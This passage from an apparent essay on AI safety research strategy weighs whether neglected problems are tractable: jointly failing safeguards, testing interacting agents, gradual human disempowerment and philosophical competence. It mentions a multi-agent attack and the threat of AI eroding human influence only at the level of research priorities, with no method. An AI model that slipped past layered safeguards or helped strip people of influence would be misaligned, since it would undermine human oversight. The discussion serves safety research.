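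Developers have made much less use of the results. Hammond and colleagues published their warnings about groups of agents more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI designed that evaluation for separate agents. For interacting agents, getting companies to run the tests now looks harder than inventing them.

Agent foundations is a less encouraging case, because capable researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on it for years before changing direction. But they were judging what they could finish before advanced AI arrived, not whether the problem could be solved at all.

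One commenter on Wentworth's post said the institute's withdrawal persuaded many others that any similar approach was doomed. If nine groups avoid a subject because a tenth tried it and gave up, their absence adds no evidence beyond the tenth group's attempt, though it can look as if all ten had examined the subject and rejected it.

These three cases aren't a fair sample. Welfare and multi-agent safety probably attracted money partly because someone could already see how to begin, so their success is weak evidence about problems that nobody knows how to start on.

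### The four problems

There is direct evidence that the joint failure of safeguards is a tractable problem, and the lack of work on it is weak evidence by comparison. Knight and Leveson measured shared failures in software, and a developer could learn a lot from a few hundred realistic attacks, even if nobody can prove extreme reliability. There is no sign that AI researchers seriously tried and gave up.

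Testing interacting agents is also tractable when one company runs them all. Companies have had little incentive to do it, which is a bad reason for neglect in 80,000 Hours' sense and so should encourage a funder. It is harder to judge whether testing agents from rival companies is tractable, because that needs someone with the authority to make the companies cooperate, which adding researchers doesn't provide.

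Gradual disempowerment is less neglected than it looks. 80,000 Hours warns people to use the same definition of a problem when they judge its importance and when they count who works on it. If the stakes are the loss of all human influence, the people working on the problem include economists and political scientists who study wages, taxation and democracy, even if most of them have never heard of gradual disempowerment. A newcomer is therefore less likely to find easy progress that everyone else has missed.

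But few people have tried to combine that knowledge with forecasts about AI, and the main paper on the subject dates only from 2025, so researchers have hardly had time to try and fail. Indicators of lost influence look achievable, but preventing the loss may not be, because the companies and governments that gain from it could resist any remedy, however well researchers understood the process.

Neglect is most worrying in the case of philosophical competence. Philosophers were arguing about what makes reasoning good long before AI existed, and they still have no agreed standard that a developer could train a model to meet. This resembles Kwa's exception for problems with no plan of attack. Dickens's claim that nobody works on the problem full-time makes the subject look more neglected than it is, because much ordinary philosophy is relevant to it.

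A reader who disagreed with Dickens argued that a superintelligence would almost by definition do philosophy better than people can. That may be true, but people would still need to know when to believe the superintelligence. Researchers probably can't produce a general account of good philosophical reasoning within a decade, but they probably can build tests of whether models recognise persuasive but invalid arguments. Hardly anyone has tried to build such tests on a large scale. Paying a few people to work on this full-time for several years would be cheap, and if they failed, funders would have a better reason for pessimism than neglect alone.
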